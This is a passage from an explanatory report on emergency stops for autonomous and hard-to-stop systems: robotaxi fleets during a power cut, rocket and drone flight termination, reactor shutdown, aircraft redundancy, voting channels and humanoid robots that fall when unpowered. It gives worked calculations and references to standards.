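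Waymo explained three days later that its cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

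A small excess of requests can cause this. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes. On an ordinary day, with 5 requests a minute, the same staff would have time to spare.

This is a common-cause failure, the kind that also limits the benefit of a second channel in a stop circuit. One event caused many cars to send the same request to the same small group of people. Spare brakes and computers in each car don't help, because no car had a fault. Waiting for advice is a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction, but a hundred waiting cars can block the streets that fire engines need. A safety case that covers only one vehicle at a time could easily omit this risk.

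The halted cars also don't fit the definitions well. They were waiting in a traffic lane with no limit on how long. Their trips had not ended, so they were not in a minimal risk condition, but they had not failed to reach one either. Regulation 185 forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, the example in the draft guidance concerns ordinary situations in which other drivers may have to adjust their speed, such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn.

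Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It has since changed the software so that each car receives information about power cuts in the area and can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks, so the cars' own decisions at dark junctions have to be good enough without them. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests that they usually are, although staff helped with some of those.

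Rules on this are only beginning to appear. A California law passed in 2024, after years of complaints about stalled taxis, lets emergency officials order a company to keep its fleet out of an area. The company must relay the order to its cars within two minutes. The law took effect in July 2026. The same month, NHTSA began collecting comments for new guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

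At the UN, Britain has proposed separating four kinds of remote support: monitoring a fleet, advising a vehicle that continues to drive itself, driving it from a distance, and disabling its driving system until further notice. The last is the nearest equivalent to an emergency stop for a whole fleet. Disabling every car at once could fill a city's streets with stationary vehicles, much as the power cut did, unless each car first found somewhere to park. Britain also suggests considering requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support does not arrive.

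## How are rockets and drones stopped in flight?

A rocket that veers towards a town cannot brake to a stop as a car can, and it may carry hundreds of tonnes of propellant. A flight termination system ends the rocket's flight by shutting down the engines or breaking the vehicle apart.

Flight termination sacrifices the vehicle and its cargo to protect people on the ground, on ships and in other aircraft, whereas a factory emergency stop also protects the machine. The aim is for the debris to fall into empty sea. While the engines run, a small steering fault can send a rocket in almost any direction. Once they stop, only gravity, air resistance and wind determine where the pieces fall, and engineers can calculate that in advance. Opening the tanks also lets much of the propellant disperse in the air, so less of it explodes on the ground.

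The main American standard is RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). The council represents the US military's test ranges, and NASA is also a member. Sweden's Esrange launch site applies the standard with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

RCC 319 requires the system to disable every engine that could reach a protected area, including the engines of a stage that has broken loose. The system must do this without detonating the propellant. Valves can shut down a liquid-fuelled engine, but a solid-fuelled motor burns until its fuel runs out. An explosive charge therefore splits the motor's casing, and the loss of pressure ends the thrust. On the Space Shuttle's boosters, this charge cut along 70% of the casing's length.

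Termination must also be irrevocable, whereas someone can reset an emergency stop and restart the machine. If people are on board, the range builds in a delay between shutting down the engines and destroying the vehicle, so that the crew can escape.

### From the tracking station to the explosive

In the traditional system, radar and the rocket's own navigation equipment track its position and speed. A computer on the ground continuously calculates the impact point, where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. A safety officer watches this point on a map, where destruct lines separate the planned route from the places that need protection. If the impact point reaches a line, the officer sends the command to end the flight.

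The command travels as a coded radio signal so that stray transmissions cannot trigger it. A receiver on the rocket checks the code and passes the signal to a safe-and-arm device, which blocks the path to the explosive charge until someone arms the device for flight. A detonator then sets off the charge. On some liquid-fuelled rockets, shutting down the engines is enough if the range accepts the risk of the rocket landing intact.

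The officer works for the range, not the company launching the rocket. Under RCC 319, range staff operate the control consoles, and the company may not activate the system without their approval. This keeps the decision to stop a rocket away from the people who would lose it.

Most factory stop circuits stop the machine when they lose power, but an explosive charge needs energy to fire, so a broken wire could leave no way to stop a rocket. If the charge were designed to fire when the circuit lost power, a loose connector could destroy a working rocket. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires that no single failure can prevent termination or cause a termination that endangers people. Designers usually fit two complete termination chains, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. They mount the two as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of the rocket, and at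 different angles where they can, so a shock that damages one may not damage the other. Some systems also end the flight if they lose power or a heartbeat signal.

### Why the decision moved on board

Ground staff have three to five seconds to abort a flight, according to *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, Mobility Engineering Technology's account of technology that NASA developed. Sending the command uses up part of that time, which leaves the officer about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide.

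A simplified example shows why seconds matter. Suppose a rocket is 50 km up, climbing at 1,000 m/s and moving out to sea at 1,000 m/s. If its engines stop, and air resistance is ignored, it comes down after

t = (1,000 + √(1,000² + 2 × 9.81 × 50,000))/9.81 ≈ 245 seconds

and lands 245 km further out. Now suppose a steering fault pushes it sideways at 20 m/s². Each second of thrust adds 20 m/s of sideways speed, which the rocket keeps throughout its fall, so the impact point moves by

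20 × 245 ≈ 4.9 km

In five seconds the rocket moves only 250 m off course, but its impact point moves about 25 km. The destruct lines have to be at least that far from the nearest town, just as a light curtain has to be well away from a robot arm. A system that reacted in half a second would need a gap of only about 2.5 km for the same fault, leaving working rockets more room to fly.

An autonomous flight termination unit on board the rocket can end the flight without a command from the ground. It calculates the rocket's position, speed and impact point from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and checks them against rules that engineers loaded before launch. A rule might set a line that the impact point must not cross, or a maximum time without valid navigation data. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit fires the charges. The rules do not change during the flight, and the unit does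 not learn from it.

SpaceX first relied on an autonomous system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. NASA began developing its own unit in 2015, when the Defense Department asked for a replacement for its ageing ground equipment. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that the developers expected the work to take a year, but it took four, with hundreds of tests and several test flights. According to the article, every vehicle launched from a federal range would need an autonomous unit from 2025. Ranges used to need days to prepare for a launch and could track at most two rockets at a time, but now each returning booster can carry its own unit.

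The article is partly about a company that sells these units, and its claim that they eliminate the consequences of human error goes too far, because people still choose the limits. They can do so months before launch, with time to check them, but if they draw a line in the wrong place on the map, the unit will apply it without an officer there to question it.

### What does 99.9% reliability mean?

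RCC 319 requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. That means the system should work at least 999 times in 1,000, as shown by evidence that a less reliable system would have had at most a 5% chance of producing.

Suppose engineers tried to show this by testing alone. If the true reliability is R, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. They need enough tests to bring this down to 5% for a system that only just reaches 0.999:

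0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They would need 2,995 tests without a failure. The table shows how quickly the number grows with the reliability required.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.990 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A hundred tests without a failure would show a reliability of only 97%. Every full test uses up a set of explosives, and a completely realistic one would destroy a rocket.

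The Range Commanders Council therefore considers the requirement met if the system complies with the standard's rules for design, component testing and checks before flight. Engineers run qualification tests on sample components under harsher conditions than they expect in flight, and never fly those samples. Each component that will fly goes through a milder acceptance test to reveal manufacturing defects. If flight data show that conditions were harsher than predicted, engineers have to qualify the design again.

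The rest of the evidence comes from analysis. An older American rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the calculation to include the reliability of every component and the effects of storage, transport, handling and maintenance. It applied the 0.999 requirement separately to the onboard equipment and the ground command system. If each just met the requirement and they failed independently, the two together would work 99.8% of the time.

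So 0.999 is a prediction based on good practice, not a measured success rate. Like the failure rates for stop circuits, it accounts for broken parts better than for design mistakes.

### Certifying the hardware, software and rules

The US Space Force runs the country's two busiest launch ranges, at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California. Under RCC 319, a range's safety office and the launch company go through the standard line by line to decide which requirements apply. The office reviews the preliminary and final designs, monitors the tests and approves a final report on the system. The range commander makes the final decisions on safety. A range that took no part in this process can insist on the original requirements.

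An autonomous unit adds software, and the standard was slow to include requirements for it. NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* describes a meeting in late 2015, when the 2014 edition still referred readers to other documents for software requirements. The Air Force unit at Vandenberg, now part of the Space Force, led the effort to add them to the standard. The 2025 edition has an appendix on safety software, with guidance on how much of the checking independent reviewers should do.

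The limits for each flight also need checking, because a unit that has worked on fifty launches may still have the wrong boundary loaded for the next one. If both redundant units were loaded with the same wrong boundary, comparing them would not reveal this common-cause failure.

### Which rockets need a termination system?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States under rules called Part 450, in force since March 2021. The FAA bases the requirement on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured if a particular failure happened. A value of 0.01 means an average of one casualty per hundred such failures.

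| Conditional expected casualties from the worst foreseeable failure | System required for flight abort | Reliability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable | 0.999 |
| From 0.001 to 0.01 | Reduced reliability | 0.900 in draft guidance |
| 0.001 or less | None | Not applicable |

The 0.900 figure comes from the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft that the agency released for comment in May 2025. A small change in the casualty estimate could move a launch from one class to the other and raise the permitted chance that its termination system fails from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. But the launch must also keep the total expected casualties among the public to 1 in 10,000 or less, and that total takes into account the chance that the termination system fails. A company with a less reliable system may therefore need a safer rocket or a flight path over fewer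 people. The draft covers only single-use systems and leaves out their software, so it gives little help to companies that want a cheaper autonomous unit.

On 9 November 2026 the FAA published three proposed amendments to Part 450, with comments open until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). None is in force yet. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announces a major overhaul for 2027.

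One proposal would let a company switch off its ability to abort for one phase of flight and switch it on again later. At present, a company may switch it off only if it won't be needed for the rest of the flight. Both versions allow this only when an abort would no longer materially reduce the risk. The change makes sense for a vehicle that has a harmless phase between two dangerous ones, but it adds the risk that the system fails to come back on.

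Another proposal concerns the limit of 0.01 expected casualties when a rocket goes off course. Some companies thought they had to meet it separately for flights that end in an abort and for flights that stray without one. The new wording would combine both outcomes into a single average, weighted by probability. Suppose an abort works in 90% of cases and leaves an expected 0.001 casualties, while the other 10% leave 0.05. The average is 0.0059, which meets the limit even though the figure for flights without a working abort is five times the limit. The FAA calls the change a clarification, but it would loosen the test for companies that had been calculating the two figures separately.

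The third proposal covers vehicles that fall out of orbit on their own, when an abort is no longer possible. Companies could show that the vehicle would break into pieces too small to cause several casualties at once.

### Two ways to get a stop wrong

The FAA defines a flight safety system's reliability as its ability both to end a flight when necessary and to let a sound vehicle keep flying. Two first flights show what happens when each ability fails.

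On 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. Four minutes later, at an altitude of 224 km, safety officials stopped receiving usable position data and ended the flight, as their procedures required. The rocket was working and on course. Rocket Lab's investigation, which the FAA oversaw, traced the fault to a contractor's ground equipment, which turned the rocket's radio signals into data. The contractor had not switched on error correction, which uses extra bits in a signal to repair damaged ones. When engineers replayed the recorded signal through correctly configured equipment, the data were good.

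This was a spurious trip, but the officials made a reasonable decision. Without position data, they could not tell a sound rocket from one whose impact point was moving towards land at several kilometres a second. Rocket Lab's own receivers had good data throughout, but the officials were not relying on them. A second source of data might have saved the flight if the officials could have trusted it as much as the first and had a rule for handling disagreements between the two.

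Rocket Lab changed its procedures for the ground equipment and made no major changes to the rocket, which reached orbit on its next flight in January 2018. In December 2019 the company began flying with a fully autonomous flight termination system. The system decides whether to end a flight without relying on a radio link to the ground, but it still has to handle bad data from its own sensors.

SpaceX's first complete Starship, launched from Texas on 20 April 2023, had the opposite problem. SpaceX reported that leaking propellant caused fires that cut the connection to the booster's main flight computer. The rocket lost control and began to tumble. The autonomous system correctly issued the destruct command and the detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, according to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. The company called the delay unexpected. The rocket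 broke up over the Gulf just under four minutes after ignition, and nobody was hurt.

Detecting, deciding and transmitting, three of the five parts of a stop, had worked, but the charges had not done enough damage to break up the vehicle. A test that counted a success whenever the detonators fired would not have revealed this, even after 2,995 repetitions. RCC 319 calls for a separate analysis of how the vehicle will break up, but the accuracy of that analysis depends on its assumptions about the strength of the tanks and the forces that will act on them.

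SpaceX strengthened the termination system and qualified it again. When the FAA closed the investigation in September 2023, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. On the second flight, that November, the system detected that the upper stage had violated one of its rules and sent a destruct command, and this time the stage broke up after the command.

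Reducing the chance of a missed termination can raise the chance of a false one, and vice versa. If either of two units can end the flight, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so wrongly, the pair has a chance of about 1 in 500. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate false terminations, but then one failed unit could prevent a necessary one. Ranges generally accept more risk to the rocket to protect people, which is easier to justify when nobody is on board and the debris will fall into the sea.

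### Stopping a drone

Military ranges can stop a drone in much the same way. For remotely piloted aircraft, RCC 319 requires that termination leave the aircraft unable to glide, so that it falls within the area the range has cleared. Moving the control surfaces to put it into an unrecoverable dive may be better than explosives. An aircraft without an autopilot must also fall this way if it loses its control link. One with an autopilot may keep flying, but it needs a separate termination link that overrides the ordinary controls.

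The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), known as RCC 323, helps range commanders decide whether an experimental drone is safe to fly. It does not cover small drones that fly under ordinary FAA rules. The drone must be no more dangerous than a piloted aircraft on a similar flight. It can meet the casualty criterion by staying over unpopulated land or by keeping expected casualties below one per million flight hours.

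Suppose a drone crashes once every 1,000 hours and each crash injures anyone within an area of 10 m². The table leaves out the protection that buildings give.

| Place | People per km² | Expected casualties per crash | Expected casualties per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open countryside | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| City | 5,000 | 0.05 | 50 |

The same drone meets the limit in the countryside but exceeds it by a factor of fifty in the city. Ending a flight on purpose also causes a crash, with the same expected casualties as an accidental one, so a termination that makes sense over an empty range could do more harm over a city than letting the drone fly on.

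Drones can stop by cutting their motors. Mobility Engineering Technology suggests that a heavy drone could come down this way without hitting people or property, and without scattering debris as an exploding rocket does. But whether it misses them depends on where it is when the motors stop. Without air resistance, a 5 kg drone flying 100 m up at 15 m/s would land about 4.5 seconds later, less than 70 m further on, and hit the ground with more than 5,000 joules of energy.

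A parachute makes the landing much gentler. If the same drone comes down at 5 m/s, it has only about 63 joules of vertical kinetic energy. But it takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 m/s carries it 160 m, perhaps from an empty car park to a busy road. A parachute also needs enough height to open. RCC 323 lists parachutes as a possible safeguard and requires evidence that any safeguard the drone depends on is reliable enough.

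A drone that has lost only its radio link can usually still fly and navigate. Many drones then follow a "fly home" routine back to the launch point or another preset place. This is closer to a driverless car's minimal risk manoeuvre than to an emergency stop, because the drone has to keep working until it lands. The Range Commanders Council wants operators to verify that the routine keeps the drone within its permitted route and altitude, and does not increase the danger to other aircraft or people below. A direct route home might cross a school or another drone's path, and a damaged drone may need a different route from an undamaged one.

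Flying home is also the wrong response if the navigation has failed, because a drone with a false position could fly in the wrong direction. It needs another way to detect the error and a different response, such as opening a parachute. Cutting the motors is best kept for a drone that is about to leave its permitted area or that nobody can bring down safely any other way. Even then, an operator who can still choose when to cut them may do better to wait a few seconds until the drone has passed a crowd.

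## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

Cutting the power is a good emergency stop only for a machine that is harmless without power. A drone over a crowd, an airliner in flight and a robot walking on two legs are all safer with the power on. Designers therefore first have to work out what their machine does when it loses power.

| What happens without power | Example | What has to keep working |
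|---|---|---|
| It is safe almost at once | A slow conveyor | Nothing |
| It becomes safe after a controlled sequence | A nuclear reactor | Cooling, for days or longer |
| It is never safe without continued function | An airliner in flight | Everything it needs to fly and land |

A conveyor can be fail-safe, meaning that a failure puts it in a safe state, usually by stopping it. An airliner can't safely stop at once, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing its function after a failure. Fail-operational systems often rely on graceful degradation, in which the system gives up less important functions as parts fail and keeps the vital ones.

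A machine can move between these groups. An airliner parked at the gate is in the same group as the conveyor. A driverless car on a motorway is closer to the reactor, because it has to steer and brake before it can shut down.

### Shutting down a reactor

In a nuclear reactor, each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons and end this chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors, this part of the stop is fail-safe because electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power cut makes them drop in.

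The core still produces heat, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. This decay heat starts at 6 to 7% of full power. A common approximation is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × (t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²)

where P₀ is full power, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. The table applies it to a reactor that produced 2,400 MW of heat for a year. The last column shows how much water at boiling point the heat would turn to steam.

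| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled off per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 153 MW | 244 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 26 MW | 41 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 11 MW | 18 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 6 MW | 10 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 3 MW | 5 tonnes |

Four of the six reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant were about this size. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors that were running, and the control rods worked. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators started to power the cooling. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the electrical switchboards. Cooling failed in one reactor after another, and within four days all three cores had melted.

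Only the last of the five parts of a stop, holding the safe state, had failed. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but one wave could reach most of them, so this was a common-cause failure. An air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running, and its power saved reactors 5 and 6.

Some newer reactor designs depend less on electric power. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a water tank above the reactor, and gravity and evaporation can cool the core for three days without pumps or operators. After that, someone has to refill the tank.

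### Keeping an aircraft flying

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. If all the computers stopped, pilots would lose most of their control. Designers therefore aim for less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. That is a hundred times stricter than the limit for PL e, the highest grade for a factory safety function. An aircraft also needs its flight controls all the time, whereas a failed stop button hurts someone only if it is needed.

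The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each containing three different processors, so that one design mistake is less likely to disable them all. Airbus flight controls degrade gracefully. Normally the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply. After certain failures they drop some of these protections, and after more failures the pilot's stick moves the control surfaces directly.

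Degradation keeps the aircraft flyable but gives the pilots a harder job at a bad moment. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. It could still fly, but the crew stalled it and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

### How many channels should have to agree?

When a missed stop and a false stop are both dangerous, designers can use several channels that vote on whether to stop. Suppose the channels fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and a 1% chance of tripping when there is none.

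If either of two channels can trigger the stop (one-out-of-two), the system misses a hazard only when both do, with a probability of 0.01² = 10⁻⁴. But it trips falsely when either does, with a probability of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. If both have to agree (two-out-of-two), the figures swap. Two-out-of-three goes wrong only when at least two channels do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 3×10⁻⁴

The best choice depends on what a false stop costs. Suppose a hazard arises on 1 occasion in 100, and missing it costs 1,000 units. If m and f are the probabilities of a missed and a false stop, and F is the cost of a false one, the average cost per occasion is

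0.01 × 1,000 × m + 0.99 × F × f

| Channels that must agree | Missed stop | False stop | Average cost if F = 0.01 | If F = 10 | If F = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 |
| One of two | 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | **0.0012** | 0.20 | 197 |
| Two of two | 0.02 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | 0.20 | **1.2** |
| Two of three | 3×10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁴ | 0.0030 | **0.006** | 3.0 |

A paper-cutting guillotine fits the first cost column, because a false stop spoils a few sheets and a missed one can sever a hand. A power station fits the second, because a false stop loses hours of output. The third is for cases where a false stop is worse than a missed one, which might include a device that automatically shuts down a small aircraft's only engine after a fire warning. With these numbers, one-out-of-two has the lowest cost when F is below about 0.1, and two-out-of-two only when F is above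 about 1,000.

Many reactors use two-out-of-four voting, so that technicians can take one channel out for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting. Failures that affect several channels at once limit how much any of these arrangements can help. If 5% of each channel's failures also affect the others, both figures for two-out-of-three rise by 5×10⁻⁴, which more than doubles them.

Flight computers cannot safely stop in flight, so they vote on what to do. With three computers, two can outvote a faulty third and carry on. If only two are left and they disagree, the vote cannot show which is wrong.

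### Why humanoid robots fall

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright because its motors constantly make small corrections, and a category 0 stop ends these along with all other movement. Counterpoint Research projects that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering society IEEE, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. Suppose its joints lock when the power goes, so that it tips over like a pole. If it starts 1° from vertical, it leans about 10° after one second and 45° after a second and a half. Its head hits the floor at

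v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

where L is its height. That is about 25 km/h. The example in the section on shared workspaces allowed a robot arm to touch a face at no more than 0.13 m/s. The fall also releases about 520 joules, more than twice the energy of a 100 kg load moving at 2 m/s. If the joints go limp instead, the robot crumples and lands closer to its feet, but nothing controls which way it goes.

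If you cut the power to a humanoid robot, "it can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*. Manufacturers told the newspaper in July 2026 that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. But few people work close to one yet, and some models now weigh nearly 90 kg.

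The fall zone is the area in which a falling robot could hit someone. Its radius is at least the robot's height, plus the reach of its arms and the distance it travels while falling. A 1.63 m robot walking at 1 m/s could easily need 3 m. Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot maker iRobot, recommends keeping the same distance from full-size walking robots, according to *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions would land with 16 times the energy, because it weighs eight times as much and its weight falls twice as far.

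### Standing still or kneeling down

The obvious alternative is for the robot to stop walking and stand still. But it cannot simply freeze in mid-stride, because its body is moving and will carry on past its feet. It has to put a foot far enough ahead to catch its weight. In a simple model, the distance from the body to that point, called the capture point, is

d = v√(h/g) = 1 × √(0.8/9.81) ≈ 0.29 m

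for a robot that walks at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.8 m up. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to complete the step first. Siemens researchers point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that stopping too abruptly can itself cause a fall.

A robot that stops by standing still also keeps its motors on. This resembles a category 2 stop, which does not qualify as an emergency stop. The Siemens researchers tentatively compare it to a category 1 stop, but category 1 ends with the power off. The software that balances the robot could also fail while someone is walking past.

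A robot can lose power without falling if it first sits, kneels or lies down in a stable position. To do so, it needs working leg motors, sensors that show which way it is leaning, software to control the descent and a clear patch of floor. Holding a heavy box changes its balance, and a person might be crouching where its knees would land.

The descent also takes a little energy. Suppose the whole robot draws 1 kW for three seconds while it kneels. That is 3,000 joules, or less than one watt-hour, which a small battery or a set of capacitors could store. Delivering it is harder, because the wiring has to survive whatever cut the main supply. Lowering the body by half a metre also releases about 320 joules, and the leg motors act as generators while they slow the descent. If the main battery has disconnected, the energy they generate can raise the voltage and damage the electronics, so the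 designer may need a resistor to turn it into heat. Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots* describes a commercial system that offers active stabilisation even after a power loss.

If the reserve supply fails too, a circuit that shorts the motor windings can make the joints resist movement. The robot then sinks more slowly, although it may still topple.

### How reliably can a humanoid stop?

The Siemens researchers had a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall, carry a cube between two stations, with a light curtain across the open side of its work area. They could assess everything up to the stop command with the usual methods. In a comparable factory circuit, two contactors then cut the power, with a rate of 1.45×10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The humanoid instead relies on a wireless message and balancing software. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, so the whole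 chain has no performance level. The researchers call this the "fail-passive gap".

The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop, much longer than any of the electronic steps before it. The paper puts the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 s, but its figures add up to nearly 1.3 s if the wireless message takes the full 192 milliseconds allowed. A person walks 2 m in 1.3 s, so the light curtain would have to be more than 2 m from the robot.

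They also interrupted the stop signal 12 times, in four different ways, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 s. This is encouraging but weak evidence. By the method used for rockets, 12 successes in a row show only that reliability is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The G1 is also small, and an average humanoid would fall with more than twice the energy.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to predict when a stop will succeed. They define a robot's stoppability as the probability that, if a stop begins now, the robot will reach a stable stance within a set time without falling, hitting something or overextending a joint. They couldn't calculate this exactly because a robot has too many joints, so they recorded a G1 humanoid at work, recreated moments from the recordings in a simulator and started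 a stop from each one.

A neural network trained on the results estimates the robot's stoppability while it works. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops early, while it still can. Most moments are easy to stop from, so Sun and colleagues concentrated their simulations on cases that had been difficult for the network. The worst error is to rate a moment as safe to stop from when it isn't.

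When stopping can itself be dangerous, an emergency stop restricts what the rest of the machine can do. ISO 13850 requires the stop to be available at all times, so a humanoid would have to avoid any movement it could not safely interrupt, such as a long stride with a heavy load, even if that made it work more slowly.

Four legs make balancing easier but don't remove the problem. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for a four-legged robot tells users to allow it up to about a metre to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

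### What manufacturers have tried

The American company Agility Robotics has several times changed the emergency stop on Digit, its humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version that relied on a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the controller failed, Digit fell over, because the design applied de-energise to trip to a machine that needs energy to stay safe.

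Agility then added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which also works if the robot loses contact. Digit lies down in a foetal position when it powers off, according to FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*. The company still kept these robots behind barriers.

"There are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots," Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade show in 2025 (Tech Briefs, 2025). She meant that none could safely share a space with people, even when they handled different objects. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work around people without barriers. It stops or sits down when people come too near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), and it signals with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches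 in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

It is sensible for the robot to kneel before anyone is within reach, but it has to detect the person early enough, which may not be possible at a blind corner. The Italian company Generative Bionics is taking a different approach, combining a sensor-covered skin that detects contact with an independent safety controller. It plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027.

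### An unfinished standard

ISO is developing a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power: ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, with a wider round of comments and voting still to come. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body.

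The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A different ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers robots in homes and shops, and its revision was at the final draft stage in mid-2026. ISO also plans a second part of 25785 on how to integrate the robots into a workplace. That part may matter just as much, because whether a falling robot hurts anyone depends on who is nearby.

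The Information reported that roboticists disagree about how strict safety rules should be. Some put safety above everything, while others fear that heavy requirements will hold the industry back. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) proposes replacing some expensive certified parts with several cheaper sensors of different kinds. Sharif's company, 3Laws, would benefit from this change, but the idea has merit because different kinds of sensors are less likely to fail at the same time. Someone would still have to show that the combination is reliable enough, and Sharif accepts that the underlying safety system must behave predictably even when the AI is wrong.

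### When danger becomes an excuse

Nathan Bivans, a member of the American group that advises ISO on robot safety, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop can make things worse for a walking humanoid. He wants robots to slow down, pause or take another route before they resort to "brutal stop conditions". He is right about the physics, but he also objects that full stops cause downtime and manual resets, which cost the owner money without endangering anyone. A manufacturer could use the safety argument to avoid downtime, and sell a robot whose software can override the stop button.

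If everyone is outside a humanoid robot's fall zone, cutting its power damages only the robot and perhaps its load. There is therefore little reason to build a fenced humanoid without a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, even if a gentler stop comes first.

The gentler stop can also fail when people most need it. Humanoid.guide mentions a robot that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. If the fault in such a case is in the software that controls the legs, a command to kneel may do nothing, because it depends on the same software. Cutting power and letting the robot fall may then be better than letting it keep flailing.

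A system that is dangerous to stop therefore still needs a defined safe state, a time limit for reaching it and a last-resort cut-off.

| System | Safe state | Time limit | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Chain reaction ended and core kept cool | Seconds for the rods, and a maximum time without cooling | Injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, if the rods fail |
| Airliner | Stationary on the ground | Flying time to a suitable airport, which regulators limit for twin-engined aircraft | Shutting down a faulty engine or computer |
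| Humanoid | Kneeling, sitting or lying with the power off | A few seconds | Cutting the motor power |

The airliner is the hardest case because shutting down the whole aircraft in flight would never make sense. Pilots can only isolate the faulty part and keep flying with the rest.

For a humanoid, the button could start the descent and a separate timer that cuts the power whether or not the robot has finished kneeling, like the timer on the lathe. The timer should not depend on the balancing software. A robot that needs two seconds to kneel may need three with a heavy load, but a longer limit also gives a faulty robot more time to move. With a three-second limit, a robot walking at 1 m/s could travel 3 m before the timer cut the power, then fall another 1.6 m in any direction. People would have to stay at least 4.6 m away, and further if the robot was carrying something or had its arms stretched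 out.

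## Do people press the button in time?

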